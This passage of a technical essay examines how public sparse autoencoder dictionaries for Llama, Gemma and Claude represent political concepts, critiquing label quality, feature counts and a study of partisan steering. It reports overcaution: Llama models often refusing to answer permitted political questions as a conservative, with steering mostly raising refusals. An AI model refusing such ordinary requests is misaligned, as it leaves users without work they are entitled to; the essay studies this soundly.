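Feature 33683 promotes "conservative" (0.32), "traditional" (0.28) and "values" (0.19), and the other leading tokens on Neuronpedia are variants of the first two words. The list includes no party, politician or opposing ideology. Two features in Gemma 2 2B promote "conservative" and "liberal" almost equally, so the Llama feature looks more specific to conservatism. But given the high score for "traditional", it may concern custom rather than politics, and it might fire on a description of a traditional wedding. The entry also doesn't show approval of conservatism,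 because a user would use these words whether asking a chatbot to defend traditional values or to attack them.

The promoted tokens closely match the label, but they may not be independent evidence that it is correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the label using a method that Neuronpedia calls "np_acts-logits-general", and the name suggests that the model was given the promoted tokens ("logits") as well as the activations.

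Feature 33666 is labeled "dystopian future political fiction". Its strongest promoted token on Neuronpedia is "dyst" (0.33), and the list also includes "Orwell" and "Fahrenheit", which point to *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Fahrenheit 451*. A keyword search for "political" would find this feature, but it represents a literary genre and would not help much in understanding how the model handles parties or elections. It fires on about 1,150 of the 1.28 million tokens in a reference corpus (0.090%). A third entry, Neuronpedia's 44188, is labeled "policy experts", which could refer to people quoted in a text or to a role that a user asks the chatbot to play.

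### What a failed label looks like

Feature 45033 is labelled "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which names a fashion brand, a set of teeth (in German), electric bicycles and trees (in French). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite seems to have listed words from the examples instead of describing what they have in common. The words share no subject, but they all contain the letter "b", and the promoted tokens on Neuronpedia include "bery" and "bers", so the feature may respond to part of a word's spelling. This would not be unusual, since Goodfire found a large group of character-related features on its map. But it is only a guess, because the other promoted tokens include "em", "ility" and "ony", and the highest score is just 0.14.

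A reader can spot this failure immediately, unlike a fluent label that describes the wrong thing, but a search for political terms would still miss a political feature with such a label. Other entries in the dictionary have the same problem. On Neuronpedia, the label for 45026 consists of the names of a video software site and a pornography site, and 44478 has no label.

### One feature, two labels

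Goodfire used Claude to label its Llama 3 8B features, while the labels for the 70B dictionary on Neuronpedia come from Gemini. Comparing the two labelling models would require a Goodfire label for one of the features on Neuronpedia. We found none, but we did not search specifically for one.

The interpretability researcher Andy Arditi trained another dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the project on misaligned personas. Neuronpedia gives two different labels for its feature 11-resid-post-aa/73780. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled it "president trump", while OpenAI's o4-mini described it as responding to the title "President". If most of the strongest examples contain the phrase "President Trump", both labels fit them equally well. Testing the feature on a short sentence about President Lincoln and another about Trump buying a hotel would show which label is more accurate.

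Neuronpedia shows two similar labels for feature 11-resid-post-aa/24753. Gemini described it as "communism and political theory", and GPT-4o mini described it as theoretical distinctions within socialist and communist ideologies. Feature 19-resid-post-aa/118848, from a later layer, is labelled "communism and socialism" on Neuronpedia. A separate dictionary by Julius Han for Llama 3 8B Instruct has features for voting and election processes (25-res-jh/33318) and for political processes and issues (25-res-jh/24596). All these models are chat-tuned Llama models, so the subjects missing from the Goodfire search do appear in other Llama dictionaries.

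### Llama Scope

Llama Scope differs from Goodfire's 70B dictionary in both model and training text. He et al. trained it on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and on SlimPajama, which is mostly web text. Neuronpedia hosts pages for it, and GPT-4o mini wrote all the labels in the table below. A feature's full identifier combines the layer, width and index, as in 24-llamascope-res-32k/5262. Neuronpedia lists the larger width as 131K, while He et al. list it as 128K.

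Most of these entries came up in searches aimed at the Goodfire dictionary. Llama Scope was not searched systematically, so the table can't show which subjects are missing from Llama Scope.

| Subject | Layer | Width | Index | Label, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 1 | 32K | 6616 | President Trump and his administration's actions or policies |
| | 7 | 32K | 19974 | Trump and his presidency |
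| | 18 | 32K | 5538 | Trump and his political actions and policies |
| | 24 | 32K | 7448 | Trump and his actions or statements |
| | 27 | 32K | 2335 | Mentions of Donald Trump |
| | 30 | 32K | 2970 | The Trump administration and its policies |
| | 31 | 32K | 1833 | Trump and associated brands or institutions |
| Biden | 15 | 32K | 25001 | Joe Biden and his political actions and statements |
| US presidency | 11 | 32K | 7285 | The position and actions of the US president |
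| | 12 | 32K | 31540 | The president and former presidents |
| Parties | 2 | 32K | 3073 | Parties, specifically Democrats and Republicans |
| | 10 | 32K | 30135 | Democratic and Republican representatives and their positions |
| | 15 | 131K | 103446 | The Republican Party and its members |
| | 24 | 32K | 5262 | Political affiliations and roles in elections |
| | 24 | 32K | 16641 | Political parties and their leadership |
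| | 31 | 32K | 6952 | Political parties and election outcomes |
| Ideologies | 9 | 32K | 24205 | Economic systems, particularly capitalism and socialism |
| | 9 | 32K | 17049 | Communism and its political and historical context |
| | 20 | 32K | 22325 | Ideologies, particularly conservative and far-right movements |
| | 23 | 32K | 254 | Political ideologies and their implications |
| | 26 | 32K | 22215 | Fascism and related ideologies |
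| Elections | 17 | 131K | 70605 | Political opinions and voter demographics |
| | 22 | 32K | 4808 | Elections and political participation |
| | 24 | 32K | 17672 | Voting statistics and election details |
| | 30 | 32K | 2946 | Electoral processes and voting mechanics |
| Gun control | 18 | 32K | 25203 | Gun control issues and policies |

#### Parties

The label for feature 5262 at layer 24 is about political affiliations in general, but its promoted tokens are specifically American. Neuronpedia lists five forms of "Republican" or "GOP", three of "Democrat" and two of "republic". "Republican" has the highest score, at 0.53. Of the plurals, "Republicans" has 0.51 and "Democrats" has 0.40, so at a feature strength of 1 the direction would raise the odds of "Republicans" over "Democrats" by about 12%. The presence of "republic" suggests that part of this slight lean comes from spelling. The feature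 fires on 0.113% of tokens, or about 3,550 times in the reference corpus.

An entry at layer 28, whose index and label remain unconfirmed, is the clearest case among the Llama entries found of a direction that favors one American political camp over the other instead of promoting both. According to Neuronpedia, it promotes "Democratic" (0.48) and "progressive" (0.43) and lowers "conservatism" (−0.31) and "GOP" (−0.25). At a strength of 1, the direction would roughly double the odds of "progressive" over "conservative". However, layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where many features help to predict the next word. The feature could simply fire where a text is about to state a politician's party, and "Democratic" would be the right prediction in a neutral report as well as in a campaign leaflet.

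A feature's effect on output tokens can also seem to conflict with its label. Feature 16641 has a label about parties and their leadership, but Neuronpedia lists "Republican" among the tokens the feature suppresses (−0.18). The feature may fire just after a party's name and help the model predict a following word such as "leader".

#### Trump and the presidency

Each of the seven Trump entries comes from a different layer with its own dictionary, so all seven could track the same information as it passes through the model. They don't show that the model divides him into seven concepts. Only some of the differences between their labels are likely to be real. At layer 1 the model has processed the text very little, so a feature there can hardly distinguish Trump's policies from the rest of his life. GPT-4o mini probably mentioned policies in that label because the example passages discussed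 them. The reference to "brands or institutions" at layer 31 is more plausible, since a feature in the last layer could help predict what follows his name, such as "Tower" or "Organization".

No entry labeled for Obama turned up in any of the Llama dictionaries. The closest match is a layer 24 feature, whose index is unconfirmed, that promotes "Obama" (0.19). Neuronpedia lists "ially" (0.28) and "-elect" (0.21) above it, which complete "presidentially" and "president-elect". The feature probably predicts what follows "president", including "Obama".

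Another presidential label is almost certainly wrong. Neuronpedia describes one entry, whose identifier is unconfirmed, as being about the concept of "presidential" and leadership. But the promoted tokens include "pres", "umably" and "byterian", which are pieces of "presumably" and "Presbyterian". The feature apparently responds to words that begin with "pres", including "presidential".

#### Elections and issues

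The entry on political opinions and voter demographics has top scores of only 0.06 on Neuronpedia, for "samples" and "hold". "Samples" would fit an article about opinion polls, but a score that low could be chance. Gun control is the only contested issue in the table. Two similar labels in Gemma Scope belonged to features that seemed to be about guns in general, so this label would also need to be checked against what its feature responds to.

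### Do chat logs produce different political features?

One might expect Goodfire's dictionary to contain features for what users ask of a chatbot, such as a speech for a candidate, and Llama Scope to contain features for politics as newspapers report it. Some labels fit this expectation. Neuronpedia labels Goodfire's feature 65011 "explain it to me", which is a request. Llama Scope has labels about election outcomes, voting statistics and politicians' statements, all common in news reports.

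The request feature isn't political, and none of the political Goodfire entries is clearly about a request. The dystopian fiction feature promotes tokens that name books and authors, but not "write" or "story". In Llama Scope, a label such as "voting statistics" would fit text from an encyclopedia as well as a newspaper.

The closest pair of entries concerns conservatism. They come from Goodfire's layer 50 and Llama Scope's layer 20, both about five-eighths of the way through their models. The Goodfire label is about traditional values and the Llama Scope label is about conservative and far-right movements. One pair is too little to establish a pattern, though people might well discuss values with a chatbot and read about movements in the news. The labels would probably differ even if the features were the same, because the two labelling models were given different kinds of text. Neuronpedia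 ran the Goodfire features on chat logs and the Llama Scope features on SlimPajama. Gemini's labels are also short phrases, while GPT-4o mini's often begin with "references to", which makes any subject sound more like reported news.

Anyone can check part of this idea with Neuronpedia's search, which runs new text through Goodfire's dictionary and lists the active features. A user could compare the results for "Write a speech against gun control" and a news sentence about a senator who gave such a speech. A feature that was active only on such requests, across several political subjects, would be a feature for political requests. To show that the chat logs produced it, a researcher would need two dictionaries for the same layer of one model, one trained on chats and the other on web text. Goodfire trained dictionaries on both for its Llama 3 8B trials, but in its account it compares only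 their general quality and doesn't discuss political features.

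## Does one model's atlas hold more politics than another's?

Keyword searches found many political entries in Llama Scope and few in Goodfire's dictionary, but uneven searching could explain that gap. A fairer method is to give two models the same political text and count the features that activate. Kabir and colleagues did this for the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. An average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma's dictionary as in Llama's, and they concluded that Gemma has a richer representation of politics. This result shows a clear difference between the dictionaries but is only weak evidence of a difference between the models.

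### Two models and 126 statements

Kabir and colleagues wanted to explain a difference in behaviour. They took 1,000 two-choice questions from an Anthropic dataset designed to detect politically liberal answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort them into topics such as abortion, gun control and tax policy. (The text gives 12 topics, but the results list 13.) They kept 126 questions for evaluation, with at least three on each topic, and used the other 874 to find directions for steering.

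Each model answered the 126 questions under nine conditions: as itself, as a liberal and as a conservative, each with no extra arguments, with liberal arguments and with conservative arguments. Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, while Gemma seldom did. Steering also shifted Gemma's answers more than Llama's. At the most responsive layer, Gemma's probability of a liberal answer ranged from 45% to nearly 100%, while Llama's ranged only from 80% to 96%. Stronger steering towards conservatism mostly made Llama refuse more.

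The team attributes this difference to "ideological depth", which combines the number of political features in a model with its ability to follow ideological instructions without refusing. On this account, Llama refuses because it lacks the features it needs to argue as a conservative, so the refusal is a "capability deficit" rather than a principled stance.

Kabir and colleagues counted features in Gemma Scope at layer 20 and Llama Scope at layer 14, both about halfway through their models. Each dictionary has about 131,000 features. Matching the widths was sensible, because width alone can change which political concepts appear. For layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found a feature in the wider dictionary that fires only on Brexit. The most similar feature in the narrower dictionaries was a general one for historical movements.

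The table gives the main counts. The ratios are calculated from them, except for 7.3, which the team reports directly.

| What the team counted | Gemma | Llama | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active on the 126 statements, in total | 18,458 | 4,412 | 4.2 |
| Features active on an average statement | – | – | 7.3 |
| Features that fired more often with one answer than with the other | 368 | 157 | 2.3 |
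| Features that fired more strongly with one answer than with the other | 334 | 167 | 2.0 |
| Features selected for closer study | 71 | 16 | 4.4 |

### Which of these features are political?

The 7.3 figure covers every feature that fires on a political statement, whatever the feature represents. "The government should raise taxes on the rich" might activate features for taxation, but also for the word "should", opinions and the start of a sentence. Gemma's total of 18,458 is 14% of its dictionary, and such a large share of a general-purpose dictionary is unlikely to concern politics.

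The gap between the first two ratios also suggests that many of the extra features are general. If the totals count each feature once, an average Gemma feature fired on about 1.7 times as many statements as an average Llama feature (7.3 divided by 4.2). Features for grammar or question format would recur across topics, but a feature for gun control would not. Running 126 questions about cooking or sport in the same format would test this. If Gemma's dictionary still had about seven times as many active features, the ratio would not be specific to politics.

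The third and fourth rows come closer to measuring political features. For these, the team compared each feature's activity on liberal and conservative answers to the 874 training prompts. The ratio falls to between 2.0 and 2.3. The threshold is still low, because any difference above zero qualifies. A feature that fired on just one more prompt with one answer than with the other would be included.

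The team also scored features by how much they changed the model's output after the neutral words "In my opinion,". The score is the change, when the researchers intervene on the feature, in

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

where *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked token the score tracks, *r* is its rank and *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The highest score was 0.88 for Gemma and 0.25 for Llama, which Kabir and colleagues take as a sign that Gemma has a few features of extremely high quality. But the average score was 0.018 for Llama and only 0.0024 for Gemma.

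Gemma's average of 0.0024 can't come from the 71 selected features alone. No score was below zero, so the score of 0.88 by itself would raise the average of 71 features to at least 0.012. An average as low as 0.0024 requires at least 367 features. The published summary therefore seems to describe the larger set in the table, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the 71.

### How many features fire on each token

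The number of features active on a token depends partly on how researchers train the dictionary. He et al. compared two dictionary designs for Llama 3.1 8B that enforced sparsity differently. The standard design had about 150 active features per token and the Top-K design about 50, yet the Top-K dictionaries reconstructed the model's activity at least as well. A count of active features in the same model could therefore be about three times as high with the standard design.

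*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), a study of partisanship in tweets, gives a more extreme example. Its standard dictionaries had 32,768 features and were hardly sparse, with more than 27,000 active on average. A Top-K version allowed only 64 active features, more than 400 times fewer, yet at layer 18 these still captured most of the information about a tweet's party. The number of active features is therefore a poor measure of how much a model represents about politics.

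Llama Scope has about 50 active features per token at both of its widths. The Gemma dictionaries from Lieberum and colleagues vary in sparsity, and Kabir and colleagues report only the width of the one they used, so the size of this effect is unknown.

If features recurred across tokens at the same rate in both dictionaries, Gemma's dictionary would need about 365 active features per token for sparsity alone to explain the 7.3 ratio. One of the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries on Neuronpedia has 84, which would explain a factor of about 1.7. Sparsity therefore probably accounts for only part of the gap, unless the team chose an unusually dense dictionary. This calculation is rough because the number of active features varies from token to token and may not be typical in political statements.

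Chat formatting could also have inflated Gemma's count. Lieberum and colleagues left out the tokens that introduce a user's message when they trained dictionaries on the chat-tuned Gemma, because the model's activity is much larger there. Kabir and colleagues excluded features that fired on the token marking the start of the text. If they kept the other formatting tokens, some features in Gemma's dictionary may have fired on them regardless of the statement. Those features would fire for every statement, which would raise the average per statement more than the total, as in the table.

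Repeating the count with each Gemma dictionary for layer 20 would show whether the gap comes from the model or the dictionary. If the ratio changed with the sparsity setting, it would mainly reflect differences between the dictionaries. If Gemma still had far more active features when both dictionaries averaged 50 per token, sparsity could not explain the gap.

### A base-model dictionary for a chat model

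Kabir and colleagues also applied Llama Scope, a base-model atlas, to the chat-tuned Llama, whereas Gemma Scope has dictionaries for the chat-tuned Gemma itself. The Llama Scope paper tests how well its dictionaries transfer by running 4,000 chatbot conversations through the chat-tuned Llama. Except at the last layer, it reports no significant increase in active features or in the damage to the model's predictions. At layer 15, next to the one Kabir and colleagues used, inserting the dictionary's reconstructions increased the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model. The paper warns that the smaller increase doesn't mean the dictionary suits the chat model better, since chats may be easier to predict from imperfect reconstructions.

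So the mismatch is unlikely to explain a large difference in the number of active features, but Llama Scope could still lack a few features that chat training created for refusing requests or role-playing.

### Guessing a statement's topic from feature labels

Kabir and colleagues also tested whether the features corresponded to political subjects. They asked GPT-4o mini to guess each statement's topic from the features' Neuronpedia labels. It assigned no category to 39% of statements when using Gemma's labels and 69% when using Llama's. In a second test, it rated how well the labels in each list fitted together, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama's scores clustered around 2, while many of Gemma's were between 3 and 5. Common themes in Gemma's lists included "political discourse" and "policy critique", while those in Llama's included "technical" and "mixed references".

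The paper's text describes the guesses for Gemma as accurate across many topics, but its chart appears to show no correct guesses for six of the 13: gun control, immigration, healthcare, tax policy, LGBTQ+ rights and traditional values. The text reports that GPT-4o mini correctly identified 34 statements about military spending, but the chart appears to place those 34 under social welfare and to show only eight correct for military spending. For Llama, the text mentions some success on tax policy, while the chart seems to put its seven tax statements under corporate regulation.

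The text also reports 155 correct guesses, although the evaluation set has only 126 statements. The total comprises 59 for social welfare, 34 for military spending, 32 for political stances, 19 for abortion and 11 for climate. GPT-4o mini must have made several guesses for some statements, or the team must have used a larger set for this test.

GPT-4o mini's prompt also included the full statement, with instructions to read it carefully and then base the classification only on the features. Any information that leaked from the statement would probably have helped with both models, so a leak doesn't easily explain Gemma's advantage. But the possible leak makes the correct guesses weaker evidence that Gemma's labels are enough to identify a topic. Leaving the statement out of the prompt would remove the problem.

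The team used labels of features whose activity differed between the two answers, which may also have made the topics harder to guess. A language model reads from left to right, so its activity on a question can't depend on the answer that follows. If the team compared the same questions with opposite answers attached, a gun control feature that fired only on the question would show no difference, so the team would have dropped it. This could explain why GPT-4o mini failed on topics for which both atlases have labelled entries.

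Llama's shorter lists also matter. If they came from the 16 selected features, they could hardly have covered 13 topics, whereas Gemma had 71 features. The test would then partly repeat the original count instead of providing separate evidence. Its result also depends on the quality of the labels.

### Removing Gemma's 71 features

A stronger test is to remove the features and see how the answers change. Kabir and colleagues did this in the November 2025 revision of their paper, which was first released that August. When they set Gemma's 71 selected features to zero, its refusals rose on most topics. Gemma began to behave more like Llama, which fits the theory that a model refuses when it lacks political features.

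However, the researchers counted any response that didn't choose one of the two answers as a refusal. Removing 71 active features might damage the model and make it ramble or ignore the format, and those responses would also count as refusals. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to remove 71 other features for comparison, but no such test appears in the main text or the appendices.

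A fair comparison would remove nonpolitical features that fire about as often and as strongly as the political ones on the same questions. Only about 14% of Gemma's dictionary fired on any of the 126 statements, so a random set of 71 features would contain about ten that fired at all. Removing that set would probably do very little, and the political features would look special simply because more of them fire.

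The result also does not fit well with the original version of the theory. According to the August abstract, removing a core political feature from a "deep" model leads to logical changes across related topics, while removing one from a "shallow" model leads to more refusals. In the November experiment, refusals increased in Gemma, which the team considers deep.

### Do refusals show a lack of political features?

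Llama may also refuse because safety training taught it to avoid certain political requests. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that erasing a "political" concept from Llama 3.1 8B reduced its refusal rate from about 63% to 15%. This is evidence against the idea that the model refuses because it has too few political concepts.

When the models answered as conservatives without extra arguments, Gemma was less consistent than Llama. Kabir and colleagues scored it 0.53 and Llama 0.76, on a scale where 1 means that a model's answers always had the same political leaning. The measure leaves out refusals, and a model can score well by always taking one side, so Llama's higher score doesn't show that it understands politics better. But the team defines depth partly as robustness, and by this measure Gemma was less robust despite having more active features. Kabir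 and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma's greater willingness to answer as a conservative came with some loss of consistency.

In the August version, they describe the feature analysis as preliminary. They also acknowledge that Llama Scope offers dictionaries only for the base model, though they found these dictionaries effective for steering the chat-tuned model. They leave the mechanism that would connect missing features to refusals to future work, and suggest tracing how features affect one another between a conservative instruction and the refusal that follows. A search found no published reply or replication.

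## Which political concepts are missing, and why?

The public atlases have clear entries for Trump, the main American parties and broad subjects such as taxation. They have far fewer for politicians outside the United States, parties outside a few countries, and office-holders and elections since 2020. They also have few entries for positions on a topic rather than the topic itself. A concept may lack an entry because it was too rare for a dictionary of that size to give it a feature, because the dictionary's training text hardly contained it, because several features jointly represent it, or because the publisher's pages don't show it. A missing entry therefore doesn't imply that the model hasn't learned the concept.

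### What the searches failed to find

A search of Gemma Scope for Narendra Modi, India's prime minister since 2014, found only feature 4496 at layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, which Neuronpedia labels "mentions of India". GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, has several features for him. Both of Neuronpedia's labels for feature 4-res-jb/6512 name Modi. Another GPT-2 feature, whose index is unconfirmed, promotes "Modi" most strongly but also promotes "Tayyip" (from Recep Tayyip Erdoğan) and "Trudeau". These features may partly track names, since Neuronpedia's strongest excerpts for one of them include passages about Lalit Modi, a former cricket official.

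British parties are easier to find than British politicians. Indian and Spanish parties turned up only in features shared with parties from other countries. The table lists the main entries and marks unconfirmed details with a dash.

| Dictionary | Layer | Index | Label, shortened | Leading promoted tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16K | 22 | 13906 | UK political parties | – | – |
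| Gemma 2 9B, 16K | 41 | – | – | "Labour", "Tory", "Corbyn" | 0.327% |
| Llama Scope | – | – | Parties and electoral outcomes | "Lib", "Lab", "Tory", "SNP" | 0.019% |
| Gemma Scope, 16K | 3 | – | – | "Tories", "Liberal", "BJP", "PSOE", "Democrat" | 0.446% |

The Llama Scope label mentions no country, but every party among the promoted tokens on Neuronpedia is British. For the feature in the last row, Neuronpedia's scores for India's BJP, Spain's PSOE and the British Tories differ by only 0.01. It probably represents parties in general, so it doesn't count as a BJP feature.

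The political references in these entries are also old. Neuronpedia lists "Corbyn" among the promoted tokens of the layer 41 feature, but not "Starmer", although Keir Starmer replaced Jeremy Corbyn as Labour leader in 2020. The tokenizer may split "Starmer" into pieces, in which case the name couldn't appear whole in the list. For an entry on party leadership, Neuronpedia shows excerpts from the 2010s about Theresa May's manifesto launch and Ed Balls.

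Outside Anthropic's lists, few labels describe a political position. One entry, whose model is unconfirmed, is labelled "mentions of political statements or positions within a text", but all ten tokens that Neuronpedia lists as promoted are punctuation, mostly a closing bracket after an exclamation or question mark. The feature may well respond to asides in brackets, which are common in opinionated writing.

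### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

Templeton and colleagues studied which concepts have a feature in the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They gave the model a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each feature fires on. A person then judged whether any of the five explanations specifically indicated the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing about the feature.

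The team judged matches strictly. In its own example, the explanation "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, while the same words with "especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count. By this standard, a feature for "Labour politicians such as Ed Balls" would not count as a feature for Balls. The method can also miss a real feature that ranks sixth or has a poor explanation.

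Even the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many. This is the part of the study closest to politics, because boroughs are units of local government. A dictionary that lacks features for some boroughs probably also lacks features for many local councillors.

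Templeton and colleagues then compared the presence of a feature with how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency needed was roughly the same in every category. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features:

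$$p_{\text{even}} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

Here *p* is the share of tokens that mention the concept, and *N* is the number of live features. The chance that a concept has a feature rises gradually around this even-odds point, so some concepts have features while some more common ones don't. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

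A possible reason is Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* times as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary devoted its *N* features to the *N* most common concepts, the rarest would have a frequency proportional to 1/*N*. Templeton and colleagues call this connection speculative.

The table applies the rule to politicians. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the rule on politicians or on dictionaries as narrow as Gemma Scope's. The Gemma Scope rows also assume that every feature is live.

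| Dictionary | Live features | A name has even odds of a feature at | Mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16K | 16,384 | 1 in 16,000 tokens | 61,000 |
| Gemma Scope, 131K | 131,072 | 1 in 131,000 | 7,600 |
| Claude, 1M | About 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million | 970 |
| Claude, 4M | About 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 370 |
| Claude, 34M | About 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 83 |
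| Hypothetical | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A senator whose name appears 500 times per billion tokens would probably have no feature in the smallest Claude dictionary but would probably have one in the middle one. She would be very unlikely to have one in a 16K dictionary, where her name would need to be about 120 times as common for an even chance. A mayor whose name appears once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. These differences in name frequency are enough to explain why a 16K dictionary has a feature for Trump but for few other politicians.

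The known densities loosely fit the rule. The rarest political entry listed earlier for Gemma Scope's 16K dictionaries fires on 0.085% of tokens, about 14 times the even-odds frequency for that width. In the wider Gemma 2 dictionaries, the rarest fires on 0.009% of tokens, about 12 times the even-odds frequency for its width. But a feature's density can be much higher than the frequency of a name, because the feature may fire on several tokens around each mention and on weakly related text.

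Political names are also harder to count than most of the concepts in the original study. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that a single unambiguous word could express, and counted them by searching for the name with a space on each side. They note that this overcounts the element lead because "lead" has other meanings. The same search would overcount Theresa May and George Bush, and it would miss "Modi" before a comma or an apostrophe.

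Making dictionaries wider would take a lot more text and computing power. If a concept has to appear a fixed number of times before an autoencoder can learn a feature for it, the text needed grows in proportion to the number of features. Suppose, for illustration, that the concept has to appear 1,000 times. A name that occurs once in 12 million tokens would then need 12 billion tokens of text, and a name that occurs once in a billion would need a trillion. Templeton and colleagues think their dictionaries probably contain orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude has. They estimate that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model.

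Chance also affects which concepts an autoencoder learns. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. They matched features between the two dictionaries in each pair and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its match was at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared a little over half of their features for GPT-2, but only about 10% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that training the same autoencoder twice on the same data may yield different concepts.

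Two dictionaries could divide the same subject into different features, so a low percentage of shared features doesn't mean that 90% of the concepts differ. Still, a retrained Gemma Scope dictionary might well include a politician whom the published one lacks, or lack one whom it includes. This is most likely for names with about even odds of getting a feature.

### Concepts missing from the training text

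How rare a concept is depends on the text the publisher used. GPT-2 small's dictionaries have about 25,000 features, not many more than a 16K dictionary, so width alone can't easily explain why they have Modi features when the Gemma Scope search found none. One of the GPT-2 Modi features fires on about one token in 2,400 (0.041%) of Neuronpedia's reference text, ten times the even-odds frequency for a dictionary of this width. Modi may come up less often in the text behind Gemma Scope, or the search may have missed his feature. Hussein and colleagues suggest that Gemma Scope's many programming features reflect the subject matter of its training text.

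The best controlled evidence that the training text matters comes from Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One used 400 million tokens from The Pile and the other 400 million from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of chatbot conversations that Goodfire also used. They then tried to rebuild the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activity on harmful and harmless requests. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary.

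The Pile dictionary had a feature related to harm, but it seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, such as the word "terrorists". The researchers suspect that harmful requests are too rare in The Pile to get their own feature, while harmful subjects are common. Similarly, a dictionary trained on web text might have a feature for gun control but none for a user asking the chatbot which side it takes.

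Kissane and colleagues also found that the training text mattered more than the version of the model. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with The Pile. They tested only one small model and trained one dictionary for each combination of model version and text, so chance could account for part of the difference.

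Later work supports the general conclusion but suggests that the effect is smaller in better dictionaries. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that further training of five layers of Gemma Scope on LMSYS-Chat-1M raised the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction from 0.86 to 0.98. The original dictionary had therefore already captured most, but not all, of the direction.

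Training on political text produces finer political features. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists concepts from a dictionary trained on speeches in the US Congress, including tax cuts for the wealthy, the debt ceiling, postal reform and criticism of Congress for failing to act. Gemma Scope's closest entries are about taxation and government spending in general. The comparison isn't controlled, because the dictionaries differed in more than their training text. But it suggests that someone who needs features for one country's politics should train on that country's debates. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes this approach more generally, using specialised autoencoders to learn one field's rare concepts without billions of features.

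Training text also has an end date. Google DeepMind announced the release of Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, so its training text can't cover the American election that November, and it can cover less than four weeks of Starmer's time as prime minister. Goodfire released its Llama 3.3 dictionary in January 2025 but trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose conversations date from 2023. Users in those conversations could ask about Trump as a candidate but not about his second term.

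McDougall and colleagues' Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025, but Google had released Gemma 3, the model it covers, in March. Gemma 3 therefore can't have learned in training that Friedrich Merz became German chancellor that May. None of these atlases can contain features learned from the politics of 2026. A feature for a well-known person may still exist, but it would reflect that person's earlier role.

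### Concepts spread over several features

A model can represent a particular thing by combining general features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, two features, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", would be enough to specify New York City. Similarly, the "mentions of India" feature and a feature for heads of government could identify Modi. Combining features saves space in a dictionary of limited size. The dictionary would need 300 features to represent three offices in each of 100 countries separately, but only 103 if it combined offices with countries.

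The labels don't always show when a combination of features represents a political concept. For example, a position on abortion could consist of one feature for the topic and another for disapproval, neither of them labeled as being for or against abortion. One way to look for such combinations is to run matched passages from both sides through the dictionary and compare all the active features.

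Conversely, two concepts can share one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, training on reconstruction can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. As in the earlier example of guns and schools, the sparsity penalty can favour a merged feature. Suppose a small party and its leader have directions of length 1 at right angles, and every mention of either activates both with a value of 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. One feature pointing midway between them, with a value of √2 ≈ 1.41, would reconstruct the same activity exactly with a penalty of 1.41λ. The merged feature would probably have just one label, perhaps for the leader, and the party would seem to be missing.

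Other concepts vary continuously, and the left-right political scale may be one of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how dictionaries represent such concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's activity for temperatures, ages, colours and days of the week forms curves or surfaces instead of separate directions. A small group of features can represent an entire curve if the same features are active all along it, or each feature can cover only one stretch, which the researchers call tiling. They found that real dictionaries often mix the two and use many redundant features, which they call dilution.

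If political ideology worked like this, one feature might fire on moderate conservatives and another on the centre, and no single entry would represent the scale. Bhalla and colleagues didn't test any political concept, so this remains a hypothesis. Their method could test it without labelled examples, because it groups features that tend to fire together or to exclude one another.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a small model's refusal direction into seven features, including ones for official language, polite phrasing and apology. Only one of them (2191) produces the opening word that causes the refusal. The same search for wrong answers, across all 32,768 features, found only features for topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. It found no general marker of a made-up answer, although the model clearly gives such answers. A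 search for a political position could likewise return only topics and styles of speech even when the model can argue for that position.

### Concepts the publisher did not show

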